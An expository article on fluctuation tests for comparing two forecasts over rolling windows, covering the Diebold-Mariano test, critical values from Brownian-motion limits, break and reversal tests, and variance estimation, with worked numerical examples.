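# Fluctuation tests: comparing two forecasts over rolling windows

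## Comparing two forecasts by their average loss

A fluctuation test compares two forecasts of the same quantity when their relative accuracy may change over time. It averages the gap between their errors over a window of fixed length, moves that window through the record one date at a time, and signals a difference if any average is far enough from zero. Giacomini and Rossi (2008) developed the test in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* to compare economic models of exchange rates with a simple benchmark, and the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published the work in 2010. Most of the method comes from the older Diebold-Mariano test, which takes a single average over the whole record.

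### Losses, loss differences and two kinds of window

A loss is a number that measures how bad one forecast turned out to be. The usual choice is the squared error, so a forecast of 2% inflation has a loss of 9 if inflation comes in at 5%. Other choices are possible, including losses that treat a forecast that is too low as worse than one that is equally far too high. Write $L_{1,t}$ and $L_{2,t}$ for the losses of the two forecasts at date $t$. The loss difference is

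$$d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t},$$

and a positive value favours forecast 2. The $T$ dates at which someone scores the forecasts make up the evaluation sample.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives a made-up example in which a survey of forecasters predicts US inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts extracted from bond prices have a mean squared error of 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but one of the two would have had a lower error even if they were equally good in the long run. We therefore need to test whether the expected loss difference is zero. Econometricians call this hypothesis equal predictive ability.

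Two different stretches of data go by the name of "window" in this literature, and it is easy to mix them up. The estimation window, of length $R$, is the past data that a forecaster uses to fit a model before making a forecast. The evaluation window, of length $m$, is the run of consecutive loss differences that the fluctuation test averages at each step. Suppose an economist refits a model every month on the latest 120 months of data, forecasts the month ahead, and keeps this up for 240 months. Then $R = 120$ and $T = 240$. If the fluctuation test averages five years of loss differences at a time, $m = 60$. A different $R$ would produce different forecasts and therefore different losses, whereas a different $m$ leaves all 240 loss differences as they were and only regroups them. (The letters vary from paper to paper. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, which documents a software package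 for these tests, write $P$ for the number of scored forecasts, and Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, write $k$ for the evaluation window.)

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, a discussion paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a quarter-page report that, as Diebold recalls, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published it in 1995, and the test became the standard tool.

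The test starts from the loss differences and needs no knowledge of where the forecasts came from. That is why it works for surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as for models. Take the mean loss difference over the evaluation sample, multiply it by the square root of $T$, and divide by an estimate of the long-run standard deviation:

$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t.$$

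The square root is there because averages vary less as the sample grows. If the loss differences are uncorrelated and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the statistic measures how many of these standard deviations the mean is from zero. When the two forecasts are equally good and $T$ is large, the statistic is approximately standard normal and falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects equal predictive ability when the absolute value of the statistic exceeds 1.96, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) states.

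The denominator needs more care, because loss differences close together in time tend to resemble each other. Forecasts made several periods ahead overlap, so one surprise spoils a run of them, and forecasters who use their information badly make errors that persist. The long-run variance takes this into account. It equals the ordinary variance $\gamma_0$ plus twice the sum of the autocovariances, where the autocovariance $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between loss differences $j$ dates apart:

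$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j.$$

The correction can be large. Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 and the correlation between loss differences is 0.5 one date apart, 0.25 two dates apart, 0.125 three dates apart and so on. The autocovariances sum to 1, so the long-run variance is 3. A mean loss difference of 0.3 over 100 dates would give a statistic of 3.0 if the data were uncorrelated, but here it gives only 1.73, which is no longer significant. Empirical studies in macroeconomics typically find positive correlation of this sort, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026).

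The analyst has to estimate the autocovariances because their true values are unknown. An HAC (heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent) estimator adds up the sample autocovariances up to a chosen lag, usually with weights that decline as the lag grows. In a short sample, the choice of lag can determine whether the difference between the forecasts is significant. Shin and Schor compare a forecast of no change with estimates of current US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Philadelphia Fed, over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The statistic is 2.79 if one ignores the autocovariances and 2.24 with a few lags, and the survey is significantly better in both cases. With more lags the statistic is 2.26, but the appropriate critical value, which allows for error in the variance estimate, is about 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant.

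A test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, which should be 5% for a test at the 5% level. Its power is how often it rejects a false one. In simulations of forecasts made twelve periods ahead, Shin and Schor found that the original Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true hypothesis 16% of the time with 75 scored forecasts and about 4% of the time with 1,000. The test also had low power in small samples. For forecasts one period ahead, after they adjusted the critical value to make the size exactly 5%, the test detected a real difference about 9% of the time with 75 forecasts and 75% of the time with 1,000. Failing to reject in a short macroeconomic record is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

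All of this assumes, as Diebold states, that the loss difference has the same expected value at every date, autocovariances that depend only on the lag, and a finite variance. The finite variance matters in practice, because *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) reports that with plausible heavy-tailed data a nominal 5% test can reject a true hypothesis as often as 70% of the time. For the fluctuation test, the constant expected value is the important part. Diebold thinks it is often a useful approximation, though not literally true of any economic series, and recommends plotting the loss differences and testing them for breaks.

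### Equal on average, or equal at every date

If the expected loss difference can move, "the two forecasts are equally accurate" has two meanings. One is that the expected differences average out to zero over the evaluation sample,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E(d_t) = 0,$$

and the other is that $E(d_t) = 0$ at every date $t$. Equality at every date implies equality on average, but not the reverse. Under Diebold's assumption the distinction disappears, since a constant that averages zero is zero throughout.

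The right version depends on the purpose. In *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, Richter and Smetanina (2020) build a test of overall equality for people who want to know which model did better across a whole historical period, including any changes along the way. The fluctuation test is for equality at every date. In an early draft of *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, Giacomini and Rossi (2007) argue that this test is useful in practice because a policymaker who picks the forecast with the best average record may overlook that its rival has been more accurate lately.

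An average can miss differences in accuracy between two forecasts in two ways. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) use both to motivate the fluctuation test in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*. One way is that differences of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose forecast 2 is better by 0.5 in the first 50 periods and worse by 0.5 in the next 50, and the loss difference has uncorrelated noise with standard deviation 1. The mean loss difference and the test statistic then both have an expected value of zero, although each half on its own would give an expected statistic of about 3.5, with opposite signs. More data with the same pattern would leave both expected values at zero.

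Something similar happens with real exchange rates. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares two forecasts of the pound against the dollar on monthly data from 1973. One uses the gap between British and American interest rates, and the other, the random walk, always predicts no change. Their mean squared errors are 0.0249 and 0.0245, and the difference is not significant in tests on the average. Yet the interest-rate forecast follows the currency's swings somewhat better up to the end of 1990 and seems to get worse after that.

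### How a short episode gets diluted

In the other case, dilution, one forecast is better for a while and the two perform equally well the rest of the time. The ranking never reverses, but including the periods of equal performance makes the average difference in loss smaller.

Suppose forecast 2 is better by 0.8 in 20 of 100 periods and equal otherwise. The noise in the loss differences is uncorrelated, with a standard deviation known to be 1. (Knowing it keeps the arithmetic clean, because an estimate from the data would partly mistake the shift in the mean for noise.) The expected mean loss difference is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the expected Diebold-Mariano statistic is

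$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.16 = 1.6,$$

which is below 1.96. Noise will carry the statistic past the threshold in some samples, but only about 36% of the time. The same calculation on the 20 periods alone gives

$$\sqrt{20} \times 0.8 = 3.58,$$

and a test on those periods would reject about 95% of the time. The 80 quiet periods have added noise to the comparison and no signal.

More generally, if the lead lasts for a share $p$ of the sample, the expected statistic for the whole sample is $\sqrt{p}$ times the one for the episode alone. With $p = 0.2$, that factor is 0.45. Iacone and colleagues also describe the average test losing more power as the stretch in which the forecasts differ gets shorter. A longer sample can therefore reduce the test's power. If the episode stays at 20 periods while the sample grows to 400, the expected statistic drops from 1.6 to 0.8. But when the lead is constant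 over the whole sample, the average uses all the evidence, and Iacone and colleagues expect it to have more power than the fluctuation test.

The value of 3.58 is not strong evidence, though, if the analyst found those 20 periods by looking for them. The threshold of 1.96 is right for a stretch chosen in advance, for example because a central bank changed its policy at the start of it. Suppose two forecasts are equally good throughout, and divide the 100 periods into five blocks of 20. Each block has a 5% chance of passing 1.96 by luck, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. A window of 20 periods can start at 81 different places, and an analyst free to choose among all of them will find a "significant" stretch even more often. The fluctuation test computes the statistic for every window and uses a larger critical value to allow for the search.

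Richter and Smetanina show with real data how much the choice of period can affect the result. They forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns using two versions of a standard volatility model that differ only in the distribution they assume for the shocks. The scored forecasts begin in December 2010. Depending on when they start averaging the losses, the Diebold-Mariano test favours one version, the other, or neither.

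### Why relative accuracy changes

Forecasting performance can change because the economy has changed and one model's parameters have gone out of date. But Rossi argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a change, and works through examples to prove it.

The following example shows that a break is not sufficient. Let the outcome be $y_t = \beta_t x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $x_t$ is known one period ahead and the coefficient $\beta_t$ changes over time. Forecast 1 multiplies $x_t$ by a coefficient estimated on the last $R$ observations, and forecast 2 is always zero. Forecast 1 is less accurate the more its estimate differs from the current coefficient, and forecast 2 is less accurate because it ignores $x_t$. Leaving estimation noise aside, they tie when the current coefficient is half the estimated one, because forecast 1 then overshoots by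 as much as forecast 2 undershoots. Rossi gives the full condition with the noise included. If the coefficient keeps moving in line with that condition, the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. A real economy is unlikely to follow such a path, but the example still establishes the logical point.

The opposite case is more realistic. Now $y_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and $\beta$ never changes. Forecast 1 is the average of the last $R$ outcomes, while forecast 2 uses $x$ and the true $\beta$. The expected difference in squared error for the forecast made at date $t$ is

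$$\beta^2\left[\sigma^2_{X,t} + \frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{j=t-R+1}^{t}\sigma^2_{X,j-1}\right] + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2_{X,t}$ is the variance of the predictor at date $t$ and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ the variance of the noise. With a long estimation window nearly all of this is $\beta^2\sigma^2_{X,t}$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the variance of the predictor rises from 1 to 4, the lead of forecast 2 grows from about 0.25 to about 1. Forecast 2 is ahead throughout, so this is a change in the size of a lead and not a reversal. A test for a break in $\beta$ would have nothing to find, which is why Rossi's advice to anyone interested in forecasting performance is to test the forecasts themselves.

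Rossi's list of causes also includes changes in the volatility of shocks and models that leave something out, such as a linear model of an economy that switches between regimes. In financial markets, forecasters may cause the change themselves, because a method that works attracts imitators whose trading removes the pattern it relied on. Rossi cites evidence that the profits of some trading rules vanished soon after publication. Chance could also explain this, since a researcher who tries enough predictors will find one that happened to work in the past, and its later failure does not reflect a change in the economy.

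## How the fluctuation test works

The fluctuation test repeats the Diebold-Mariano calculation in every window of $m$ consecutive dates and keeps the largest result. Because it keeps only the largest, its critical value has to be above 1.96, and most of the theory concerns how much higher it should be.

### The hypothesis and the statistic

The null hypothesis, which is the one the test may reject, is that the expected loss difference is zero at every date:

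$$H_0: E(d_t) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Krueger writes in *Fluctuation test*, the manual page of a program that runs the test, that under the alternative hypothesis the two forecasts perform differently at one or more dates. The analyst does not have to say in advance which forecast is better, when, or how often the better forecast changes.

For an even window length $m$, the statistic at date $t$ is

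$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j,$$

and the test rejects if the largest $|F_t|$ over all windows exceeds the critical value. Dividing a sum by $\sqrt m$ is the same as multiplying the mean by $\sqrt m$, so each $F_t$ is a Diebold-Mariano statistic for its own stretch of $m$ dates. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the long-run standard deviation comes from the whole evaluation sample, which puts every window on the same scale. (Rossi describes a variant that estimates it afresh in each window.)

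With $T = 100$ and $m = 30$, there are 71 windows. The first covers dates 1 to 30 and is assigned to $t = 16$, and the last covers dates 71 to 100 and is assigned to $t = 86$. The first 15 dates and the last 14 therefore have no value.

To test only whether forecast 2 was ever better, one can drop the absolute value. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses a one-sided version like this, in which only large positive values count against the hypothesis. It also contrasts the fluctuation test's fixed window length with a scan over intervals of unknown length. The difference matters because the usual critical value is not adjusted for the extra search involved in trying several values of $m$ and reporting the most favourable one.

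The test cannot detect every departure from the null, because it uses only averages over $m$ dates. Suppose forecast 2 is better for 15 dates, then worse by the same amount for the next 15, and this pattern repeats throughout the sample. With $m = 30$, every window contains exactly one full cycle, so the expected value of every $F_t$ is zero. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation will weaken the test whenever the better forecast changes quickly relative to the window length.

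### Why the critical value exceeds 1.96

The derivation starts from partial sums. Add up the loss differences from the first date to date $rT$, where $r$ runs from 0 to 1, and scale the result:

$$B_T(r) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t \le rT} d_t.$$

If the null is true, this running total fluctuates without drift. The ordinary central limit theorem implies that its value at any one $r$ is approximately normal in a long sample. A functional central limit theorem extends this to the whole path, which approaches a Brownian motion $B$, a continuous random path that starts at zero. The change in $B$ over any interval is normal with mean zero and variance equal to the interval's length, and changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent.

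The sum inside a window is the difference between two partial sums, one at the end of the window and one just before its start. If the window starts at the fraction $s$ of the sample and has length $m = \mu T$, then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{\text{window}} d_j = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T}\,[B_T(s+\mu) - B_T(s)]}{\sigma\sqrt{\mu T}} = \frac{B_T(s+\mu) - B_T(s)}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

Both $\sigma$ and $T$ cancel. Replace $B_T$ by its limit, take the largest absolute value over all starting points, and the test statistic approaches

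$$\sup_{0 \le s \le 1-\mu} \frac{|B(s+\mu) - B(s)|}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

Iacone and colleagues give the same limit, written in terms of the centre of the window instead of its start. The limit does not depend on the forecasts, the loss function or the size of the errors, so the same critical values apply to every application with the same window share $\mu$. The result relies on a good estimate of $\sigma$ and on the noise being about equally large throughout the sample. A stretch with noisier losses would produce large values of $F_t$ too often.

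At any single $s$ the ratio is standard normal, so 1.96 would be the right threshold. The supremum is the largest of many such ratios, which are far from independent. The ratios for two windows that start a fraction $h$ of the sample apart have a correlation of $1 - h/\mu$, or zero once the windows stop overlapping. With $m = 30$, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 dates, and their ratios have a correlation of 0.97.

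The supremum does not have a standard distribution, so its critical values come from simulation, as *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes. One simulates many random walks and computes the largest standardized window change in each. The 5% critical value is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed, which is 3.012 for $\mu = 0.3$.

Simple arithmetic shows why the critical value has to be in that region. In a sample of 100 dates with independent normal noise of known variance, three windows of 30 dates fit without overlapping, and at least one of their three independent statistics exceeds 2.39 in absolute value 5% of the time. The search covers these three windows and others, so the critical value cannot be lower than 2.39. The chance that at least one of the 71 windows exceeds a threshold is at most 71 times the chance for one window. This bound is 5% at a threshold of 3.39,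 so the critical value cannot be higher than that. Overlap keeps it below this upper limit, because a window that shares most of its data with its neighbour is unlikely to produce a new extreme.

The same reasoning gives limits for other window shares:

| Window share $\mu$ | Windows that fit without overlap | Critical value at least | All windows ($T = 100$) | Critical value at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
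| 0.1 | 10 | 2.80 | 91 | 3.46 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.39 | 71 | 3.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.24 | 51 | 3.30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.96 | 11 | 2.84 |

Shorter windows give the test more chances to find a large difference by luck, so the critical value rises as $\mu$ falls. At $\mu = 1$ there is only one window, and the test is the same as the Diebold-Mariano test, with its threshold of 1.96. Krueger's program accepts window shares from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and tests at the 5% or 10% level, using the critical values that Giacomini and Rossi tabulated in 2010.

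The derivation holds $\mu$ fixed as the sample grows, so a sample twice as long has a window twice as long. Statisticians more often let the window become a vanishing share of the sample, which would let them estimate the expected loss difference at each date precisely with enough data. Giacomini and Rossi (2012), in *Model Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, tried both approaches on a related problem, comparing how well two models fit the data used to estimate them. The vanishing window gives more power in theory, but its approximation was poor in simulations, and they did not recommend it for samples of the size macroeconomists usually have. The drawback of the fixed share is that the test assesses relative accuracy only as an average over the window.

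### A reversal that the average misses

Suppose there are 100 dates and the expected loss difference is $+0.8$ in the first half and $-0.8$ in the second, so forecast 2 leads and then forecast 1 leads by as much. The noise is independent and normal, with a standard deviation known to be 1. The expected Diebold-Mariano statistic is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.8 - 50 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.$$

In this case the test statistic has exactly the same distribution as it would if the forecasts were equally good at every date, so the test rejects 5% of the time.

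Now use windows of 30 dates. A window that lies wholly inside the first half has an expected statistic of

$$\frac{30 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{30}} = 4.38,$$

and one wholly inside the second half has $-4.38$. Either is well beyond 3.012. A single window inside one of the halves passes the critical value about 91% of the time, and since the sample contains an independent window in each half, the fluctuation test rejects at least 99% of the time.

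The gain is smaller when one forecast leads only briefly. In the earlier example, where forecast 2 leads by 0.8 for 20 of 100 dates, the Diebold-Mariano test rejects about 36% of the time. A window of 30 dates that contains the whole episode has an expected statistic of $16/\sqrt{30} = 2.92$, slightly below the critical value of 3.012, so that window alone would lead to rejection about 46% of the time. The full fluctuation test rejects more often than that, because 11 different windows contain the whole episode. Even so, its larger critical value offsets much of the advantage of using short windows.

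These calculations make the test look better than it would on real data, where the analyst has to estimate $\sigma$ and a large reversal inflates the estimate.

### Reading the plotted path

Analysts usually plot $F_t$ against the date, with horizontal lines at plus and minus the critical value. Values above the upper line favour forecast 2, and values below the lower line favour forecast 1. If the null is true, the entire path stays between the lines with 95% probability, so crossing either line, even briefly, is enough to reject the null at the 5% level.

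Giacomini and Rossi suggest that, after a rejection, researchers look at the path to see when each model performed better. The reversal example shows how far off the dates read from the path can be. The table shows the example's expected path as the window moves across the change, which occurs after date 50.

| Dates in the window | Date at which it is plotted | Dates after the change | Expected $F_t$ |
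|---|---|---|---|
| 21–50 | 36 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 25–54 | 40 | 4 | 3.21 |
| 26–55 | 41 | 5 | 2.92 |
| 36–65 | 51 | 15 | 0 |
| 46–75 | 61 | 25 | −2.92 |
| 47–76 | 62 | 26 | −3.21 |
| 51–80 | 66 | 30 | −4.38 |

The abrupt switch becomes a steady slope 30 dates long. The two forecasts were never equally good, but someone who took the lines literally would conclude that forecast 2 was better through date 40, the two were equally good from 41 to 61, and forecast 1 was better from 62. The point where the path crosses zero is a better guide to when a symmetric reversal happened, although noise will move it. If one lead is larger than the other, the crossing will also be off-centre.

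The path also looks smoother than the underlying data because neighbouring values share nearly all their observations. Even pure noise produces long, gentle waves, so a gradual rise in $F_t$ is not evidence that relative accuracy changed gradually.

A significant value in one window and an insignificant one in another also does not show that accuracy differed between the two windows. Suppose $F_t$ is 3.2 in one window and 1.2 in a non-overlapping window. The gap is 2.0, and the difference between two independent statistics has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard deviations, which would not be significant even if the analyst had chosen the two windows in advance.

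The newest window can also mislead someone choosing a forecast for tomorrow, because it reaches $m$ dates back. Suppose forecast 2 led by 0.8 up to date 90 and forecast 1 has led by 0.8 since then. At date 100, the newest window contains 20 dates from before the change and 10 from after it. Its expected statistic is $+1.46$, which still favors forecast 2 even though forecast 1 is now better.

A constant advantage also leads to rejection. If forecast 2 is better by 0.8 at all 100 dates, every window has an expected statistic of 4.38 and the whole path lies above the upper line. The test is right to reject the null, which is false, even though nothing has changed over time. The Diebold-Mariano test, which uses the average over all 100 dates, is better at detecting a smaller constant lead. A lead of 0.3 gives an expected Diebold-Mariano statistic of 3.0, against a threshold of 1.96, while each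 window of 30 dates has an expected statistic of 1.64, against a threshold of 3.012.

### Tests for a reversal or a change

Giacomini and Rossi proposed a second test along with the fluctuation test, for cases where relative performance switches once and then stays switched. They call it the one-time reversal test. Its null hypothesis is the same, an expected loss difference of zero at every date. For each possible date $t$ of the switch, it adds two quantities, which Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, write out in full. One is the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic,

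$$LM_1 = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2 T}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{T} d_j\right)^2,$$

and the other measures the difference between the averages before and after the switch:

$$LM_2(t) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2 T}\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{t}{T}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{t} d_j - \frac{t}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} d_j\right)^2.$$

Write $\bar d_1$ for the mean loss difference up to date $t$ and $\bar d_2$ for the mean afterwards. A little algebra gives

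$$LM_1 + LM_2(t) = \frac{t\,\bar d_1^2 + (T-t)\,\bar d_2^2}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

so the sum is large if either part of the sample has a mean far from zero. The test takes the largest value over all switch dates between 15% and 85% of the way through the sample and compares it with a critical value that allows for this search.

In the reversal example, with the means at their expected values and the split at date 50, $LM_1$ is 0 and $LM_2$ is 64. The 5% threshold for a split chosen in advance is 5.99. If forecast 2 had a constant lead of 0.8 instead, $LM_1$ would be 64 and $LM_2$ would be 0, and the test would reject just as strongly. So this test, like the fluctuation test, cannot by itself distinguish a change from a constant lead.

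Rossi recommends the fluctuation test for small, continuous changes and the one-time reversal test for large, abrupt ones. Giacomini and Rossi illustrate the trade-off with two made-up cases. In the first, relative performance jumps at mid-sample. The one-time reversal test recovers its path accurately, while the rolling window smooths out the jump. In the second, relative performance drifts, and the one-time reversal test still rejects its null hypothesis but shows the drift as a single step.

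To ask whether relative accuracy changed at all, one needs a different null hypothesis:

$$H_0: E(d_t) = c \quad \text{for all } t,$$

where $c$ can be any constant. Martins and Perron recommend two standard tests of a constant mean for this purpose. The sup-Wald test, which Andrews proposed in 1993, fits one mean to the whole sample and then two means, one on each side of a possible break at date $t$. It measures how much the second mean reduces the sum of squared deviations:

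$$W(t) = \frac{SSR - SSR(1,t) - SSR(t+1,T)}{\hat\sigma_W^2}.$$

Here $SSR$ is the sum of squared deviations from the overall mean, and the other two terms are the same sums for each part, taken around that part's own mean. The test takes the largest $W(t)$, again leaving out the first and last 15% of dates. Apart from the variance estimate, $W(t)$ equals $LM_2(t)$. The sup-Wald test is in effect the one-time reversal test without the average, so a constant lead has no effect on it.

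A test designed for one break can do badly when a lead is temporary. If the 20-date episode falls in the middle of the sample, the expected loss difference is 0 for 40 dates, 0.8 for 20 and 0 for 40. With the means at their expected values and a variance of 1, the best single break reduces the sum of squares by only 1.71, while two breaks, one at each end of the episode, reduce it by 10.24. The UDmax test, from a 1998 paper by Bai and Perron, allows for more than one break. It finds the best fit for each number of breaks from one to five, divides each reduction in the sum of squares by the number of breaks, and takes the largest result, which here is 5.12.

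Neither the sup-Wald nor the UDmax test can detect a lead that never changes, so Martins and Perron combine them with a test on the average loss difference. The analyst first applies the sup-Wald or UDmax test and, if it rejects, concludes that relative accuracy changed. If it does not reject, the analyst tests whether the average loss difference is zero, and a rejection indicates a constant lead. Martins and Perron prefer this two-step procedure to the fluctuation test partly because, in their simulations, the fluctuation test lost power against large changes once they allowed for serial correlation.

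The stated rate of false rejection for the procedure, $0.95 \times 0.05 = 4.75\%$, counts only rejections in the second step. If two forecasts are equally good at every date, the first step also rejects wrongly 5% of the time. In large samples the two steps are independent, because the tests for a break use only deviations from the overall mean, so the chance of at least one false rejection is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Running each step at the 2.5% level would reduce the total to just under 5%.

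Unlike the fluctuation test, the procedure can distinguish changing relative accuracy from constant relative accuracy. But a change need not be a reversal. If forecast 2's lead falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the first step should reject in a long enough sample, even though forecast 2 was the better choice throughout. The analyst still has to estimate the average in each part of the sample to find out which forecast was ahead.

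### Forecasting methods or underlying models

When a forecast comes from a model with estimated parameters, part of its error is due to the estimation. Whether that part should count depends on what one wants to compare. Giacomini and White (2006) count it. Their hypothesis concerns the expected loss of the forecasts as actually made, with parameters fitted on a limited window of $R$ observations. They therefore compare forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the choice of $R$. West (1996) compares the models themselves, at the parameter values one would find with unlimited data.

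Rossi describes this as the difference between accuracy in finite samples and accuracy in population. The finite-sample version suits practitioners, who have to work with the data they have, and the population version suits researchers who want to know which model describes the economy correctly.

Two forecasting methods can be equally accurate even when the models behind them are not. Suppose the outcome is $y_t = c + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1. Forecast 1 is always zero, and forecast 2 is the average of the last $R$ outcomes. Forecast 1 has an expected squared error of $1 + c^2$ because it ignores the constant. Forecast 2 has an expected squared error of $1 + 1/R$ because it estimates the constant with error. If $c = 0.1$ and $R = 100$, both are 1.01, so the methods are equally accurate. But the model behind forecast 2 is more accurate, because its expected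 squared error would be 1 if it used the true value of $c$.

The fluctuation test is available for both purposes. For methods, the analyst applies it to the loss differences as they stand. For models, the variance estimate generally has to allow for the estimation error in the parameters, which Rossi warns may be hard to do in practice. A simpler correction exists for the common case in which forecast 1 is always zero and forecast 2 is a regression forecast $f_t$. If the outcome is truly unpredictable, $f_t$ is nothing but noise, and on average it adds $f_t^2$ to the squared error of forecast 2. Clark and West proposed in 2006 to take that amount off. The adjusted loss difference, which Martins and Perron also use, is

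$$y_t^2 - \left[(y_t - f_t)^2 - f_t^2\right] = 2 y_t f_t.$$

In the example with $c = 0.1$ and $R = 100$, the ordinary loss difference has an expected value of zero and the adjusted one has an expected value of $2c^2 = 0.02$. With enough data, a test on the adjusted differences would reject, while a test on the ordinary differences would reject only at its false-alarm rate. These results would be consistent, because the constant is nonzero but estimating it from 100 observations adds as much expected loss as including it removes.

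### An objection to the conditional hypothesis

Giacomini and White also considered a stronger hypothesis than equality on average. It requires the expected loss difference to be zero given everything known when the forecasts are made:

$$E(d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t) = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ stands for the information available at date $t$. If this holds, nobody can use current information to predict which forecast will do better next time.

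Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, show that the hypothesis is very hard to satisfy. With squared errors, the loss difference factorizes:

$$d_{t+1} = 2\,(f_{1,t} - f_{2,t})\left(\frac{f_{1,t} + f_{2,t}}{2} - y_{t+1}\right).$$

Both forecasts are known at date $t$, so the only unknown is the outcome. If the forecasts differ, the conditional expectation of the product is zero only when

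$$E(y_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t) = \frac{f_{1,t} + f_{2,t}}{2}.$$

The best possible forecast would have to lie exactly halfway between the two at every date. Both forecasts contain estimation errors, so the expected outcome would have to vary with those errors. Zhu and Timmermann prove that this halfway condition fails for standard pairs of regression models. It fails even without estimated parameters if both forecasts use only a limited stretch of recent data and the expected outcome depends on older data, as it does in many common time-series models.

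In the example with a constant, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, even though their conditional expected losses differ. Forecast 2 is $\bar y_t$, the average of the last 100 outcomes, and the conditional expected loss difference is $\bar y_t(2c - \bar y_t)$. When the estimate equals the true value of 0.1, this difference is $+0.01$ and forecast 2 is better. When the estimate is 0.3, it is $-0.03$ and the forecast of zero is better. Someone who knew $c$ could therefore use $\bar y_t$ to choose the better forecast each day. Averaged over all the values that $\bar y_t$ can take, the expected loss difference is $c^2 - 1/R$, which is zero here. It is zero at every date because every estimate uses the same number of observations.

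The null hypothesis of the fluctuation test is this unconditional equality, which can still hold despite the objection. The objection does, however, rule out a simpler variance calculation. Under the conditional hypothesis, one-step-ahead loss differences are uncorrelated, so an ordinary variance is enough. Without that hypothesis, overlapping estimation windows make the loss differences correlated for up to $R$ dates, so the analyst needs the long-run variance.

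This way around the problem also requires a fixed $R$. If forecast 2 used all past outcomes instead of the last 100, its estimation error would shrink as data accumulated, and the expected loss difference after $n$ observations would be $c^2 - 1/n$. With $c = 0.1$, that is $-0.01$ after 50 observations, zero after 100 and $+0.005$ after 200. The two methods would be equally accurate on only one date, so the fluctuation test's null would be false even though nothing in the economy had changed.

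## How the variance estimate scales the test

Most of the calculations so far treated the standard deviation of the noise as known. In practice the analyst must estimate it, and every value of $F_t$ is inversely proportional to the estimate. If $\hat\sigma$ is twice the true standard deviation, a path that should reach 4.38 reaches only 2.19 and stays between the lines at ±3.012. Much of the dispute over how far to trust the fluctuation test concerns this estimate.

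### Choosing a denominator

The simplest estimate is the ordinary sample variance of all $T$ loss differences. It uses every date, so it is fairly precise, but it is only right if the loss differences are uncorrelated. A full-sample HAC estimate adds the autocovariances:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{q}\right)\hat\gamma_j.$$

The declining weights are called Bartlett weights, and $q$ is the bandwidth. With $q = 5$ the first four lags get weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and with $q = 1$ the estimate is the ordinary variance. Giacomini and Rossi suggested an estimate of this form but, as Martins and Perron point out, gave no advice on choosing $q$ and used the ordinary variance in their own simulations and applications.

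If the correlation between successive loss differences is 0.75 and fades geometrically, a statistic that uses the ordinary variance is 2.6 times too large. Martins and Perron simulated this case with a bandwidth of 2, and the tests rejected a true null hypothesis nearly 70% of the time.

The analyst can also estimate a separate variance in each window, as Rossi describes. If relative accuracy is constant within a window, changes outside it then do not affect the denominator. In the reversal example, a window inside either half would have a variance near 1 and a statistic near 4.38.

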